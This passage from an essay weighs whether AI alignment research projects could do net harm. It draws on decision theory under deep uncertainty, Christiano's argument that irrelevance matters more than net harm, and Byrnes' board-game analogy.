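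Both versions can also rank options in a circle. Suppose three projects affect three people, and each project has a completely unclear effect on one of them.

| | Ann | Ben | Carl |
|---|---|---|---|
| Project 1 | Unclear | 0 | 1 |
| Project 2 | 1 | Unclear | 0 |
| Project 3 | 0 | 1 | Unclear |

When we compare projects 1 and 2, only Carl is left, and he does better under project 1. Project 2 beats project 3 because of Ann, and project 3 beats project 1 because of Ben. Each project is therefore worse than one of the others. The paper replies that a natural extension of its rule to a series of choices prevents people from trading in circles until they are worse off.

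Bracketing also changes what counts as the better option. In the discussion of *Bracketing cluelessness*, a commenter stressed that bracketing isn't a shortcut to higher expected value. It sets most of the future aside, so it can't show whether an alignment project improves the future as a whole.

### Choosing projects with fewer routes to harm

A more practical response is to prefer projects that have few ways to go wrong. The invented project has a benefit term of 50 and a harm term of 48, so its expected value is 2. A more modest project with terms of 10 and 2 has an expected value of 8. If the model includes only half of the harm in each case, the first project's value falls to −46, but the second is still worth 6. The second project's value stays positive until the true harm is five times the amount in the model.

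This is a strong reason to want a wide margin between benefit and harm, but counting routes to harm is a poor way to measure that margin. A project with one very dangerous route can be worse than one with ten minor routes. A new project may also seem to have few routes because nobody has looked for them. RLHF has a long list of suspected harms partly because people have argued about it for years.

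Even cautious choices can have side effects. DiGiovanni considers a donor who saves money until a better opportunity comes up. Others may follow the example and save money they would have spent on something urgent and valuable. He admits that this can seem like nitpicking, but argues that we notice intended effects more easily than unintended ones. For a donor who quietly saves a modest sum, the worry seems small compared with the dangers of a project that many companies will adopt.

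### Acting on a best guess

Some people would accept that they are missing a great deal and choose the option that looks best anyway. *A case for ignoring unawareness*, an entry in the 2026 competition, gives a pragmatic reason for doing so. If DiGiovanni is right, no choice is better than any other, so we lose nothing by assuming he is wrong.

DiGiovanni replies that his argument leaves the value of an action undetermined rather than zero. Suppose a funder is 90 percent confident that the model is reliable and the project is worth 2. If the project would otherwise be worth nothing, its expected value is 1.8, and the funder should go ahead. But if it could otherwise be worth anything from −1,000 to +1,000, its expected value could be anywhere from −98.2 to +101.8, and the small gain from the reliable model isn't enough to decide whether to fund it.

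This defeats the pragmatic argument only if the wide range is justified. *The Train to Arbitraryland*, another entry, objects that it is unclear where our understanding becomes too coarse to trust a best guess. DiGiovanni draws the line where a comparison starts to depend on arbitrary choices about missing details, and he thinks comparisons about the far future are well past it. But people will disagree about which choices are arbitrary, so his criterion doesn't give a funder a definite test.

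According to DiGiovanni's summary, someone who thinks we can always form a best guess about all the consequences should try to include as many strange considerations as possible. For an alignment project, that means putting at least rough numbers on the mechanisms in Schmied's list rather than returning to the original model. The resulting guess may still be wrong, but not because it left those mechanisms out.

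### Why some researchers think net harm is the lesser worry

Christiano was once asked to imagine that a hundred years had passed and his research had clearly turned out to be bad for the long-term future. He suggested that he might have crowded out better researchers, persuaded people of something false, made irresponsible projects look respectable, made people worry less about alignment, or brought dangerous AI closer. But he thought that for people making a serious effort to do good, the possibility that their work doesn't matter is usually much more important than the possibility that it does net harm.

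His main reason was that it is hard to change the world a lot by accident. Even someone trying full-time to speed up AI would be a small part of that effort, while a safety researcher is a much larger part of the safety effort. Suppose there are 1,000 safety researchers and 100,000 people working to make AI more powerful. One safety researcher does 0.1 percent of the safety work. If the same person accidentally speeds up AI a tenth as much as an ordinary developer does, they contribute about 0.0001 percent of the work on making AI more powerful. The harm would equal the benefit only if a given percentage of AI progress were 1,000 times as bad as the same percentage of safety work is good.

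One commenter replied that safety researchers may understand something important about AI that the rest of the field has missed, and could then have a much larger effect on AI progress. If their accidental contribution equaled the work of 100 ordinary developers, the two percentages would be the same. RLHF may have been an example, although Christiano thinks its effect on timelines was small. He also made exceptions for attempts to gain political power or undermine other people's plans, and was sympathetic to more caution in biosecurity.

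Whether irrelevance is the larger worry depends on how close the project is to break-even. The table compares two projects that each have a 10 percent chance of having any effect.

| Benefit and harm terms if the project has an effect | Expected value now | If the chance of an effect doubles | If the harm disappears |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 and 2 | 0.6 | 1.2 | 0.8 |
| 50 and 48 | 0.2 | 0.4 | 5 |

Christiano's advice suits the first project, because making the work more relevant adds more value than making it safer. The second project gains far more from removing the harm. He could reply that few serious projects are like the second one, since he thinks people who worry about large downsides often make big errors in their estimates. That reply would be a claim about the sizes of B and H, so people would have to check it for each kind of work.

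Researcher Steven Byrnes (steve2152) defended safety research with an analogy. Two equally skilled teams are about to play a complicated new board game, and each gets the rulebook for an hour. One team studies it and plans, while the other throws it away and watches television. The first team has no feedback and may plan badly, but Byrnes would still bet on it. He likewise thought that having a researcher study how a sign error could reverse an AI system's goals was better in expectation than having nobody study it.

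MichaelStJules accepted that private research is mostly harmless apart from the time it takes, but didn't think this made it good in expectation. Publishing is riskier because readers may have different goals. For example, a paper on preventing extreme suffering might take attention away from preventing extinction, though it might also help people working on the two problems cooperate.

The board game also leaves out the main ways in which alignment research could do harm. In the game, a team's planning can't make play start earlier, and the other team can't use the plans for something else. A published alignment method can lead a company to deploy a system sooner, or help a dictator control one. Byrnes was objecting to a general feeling that nobody can know whether they are helping. He strongly supported asking what could go wrong with each project and comparing that with the benefits.
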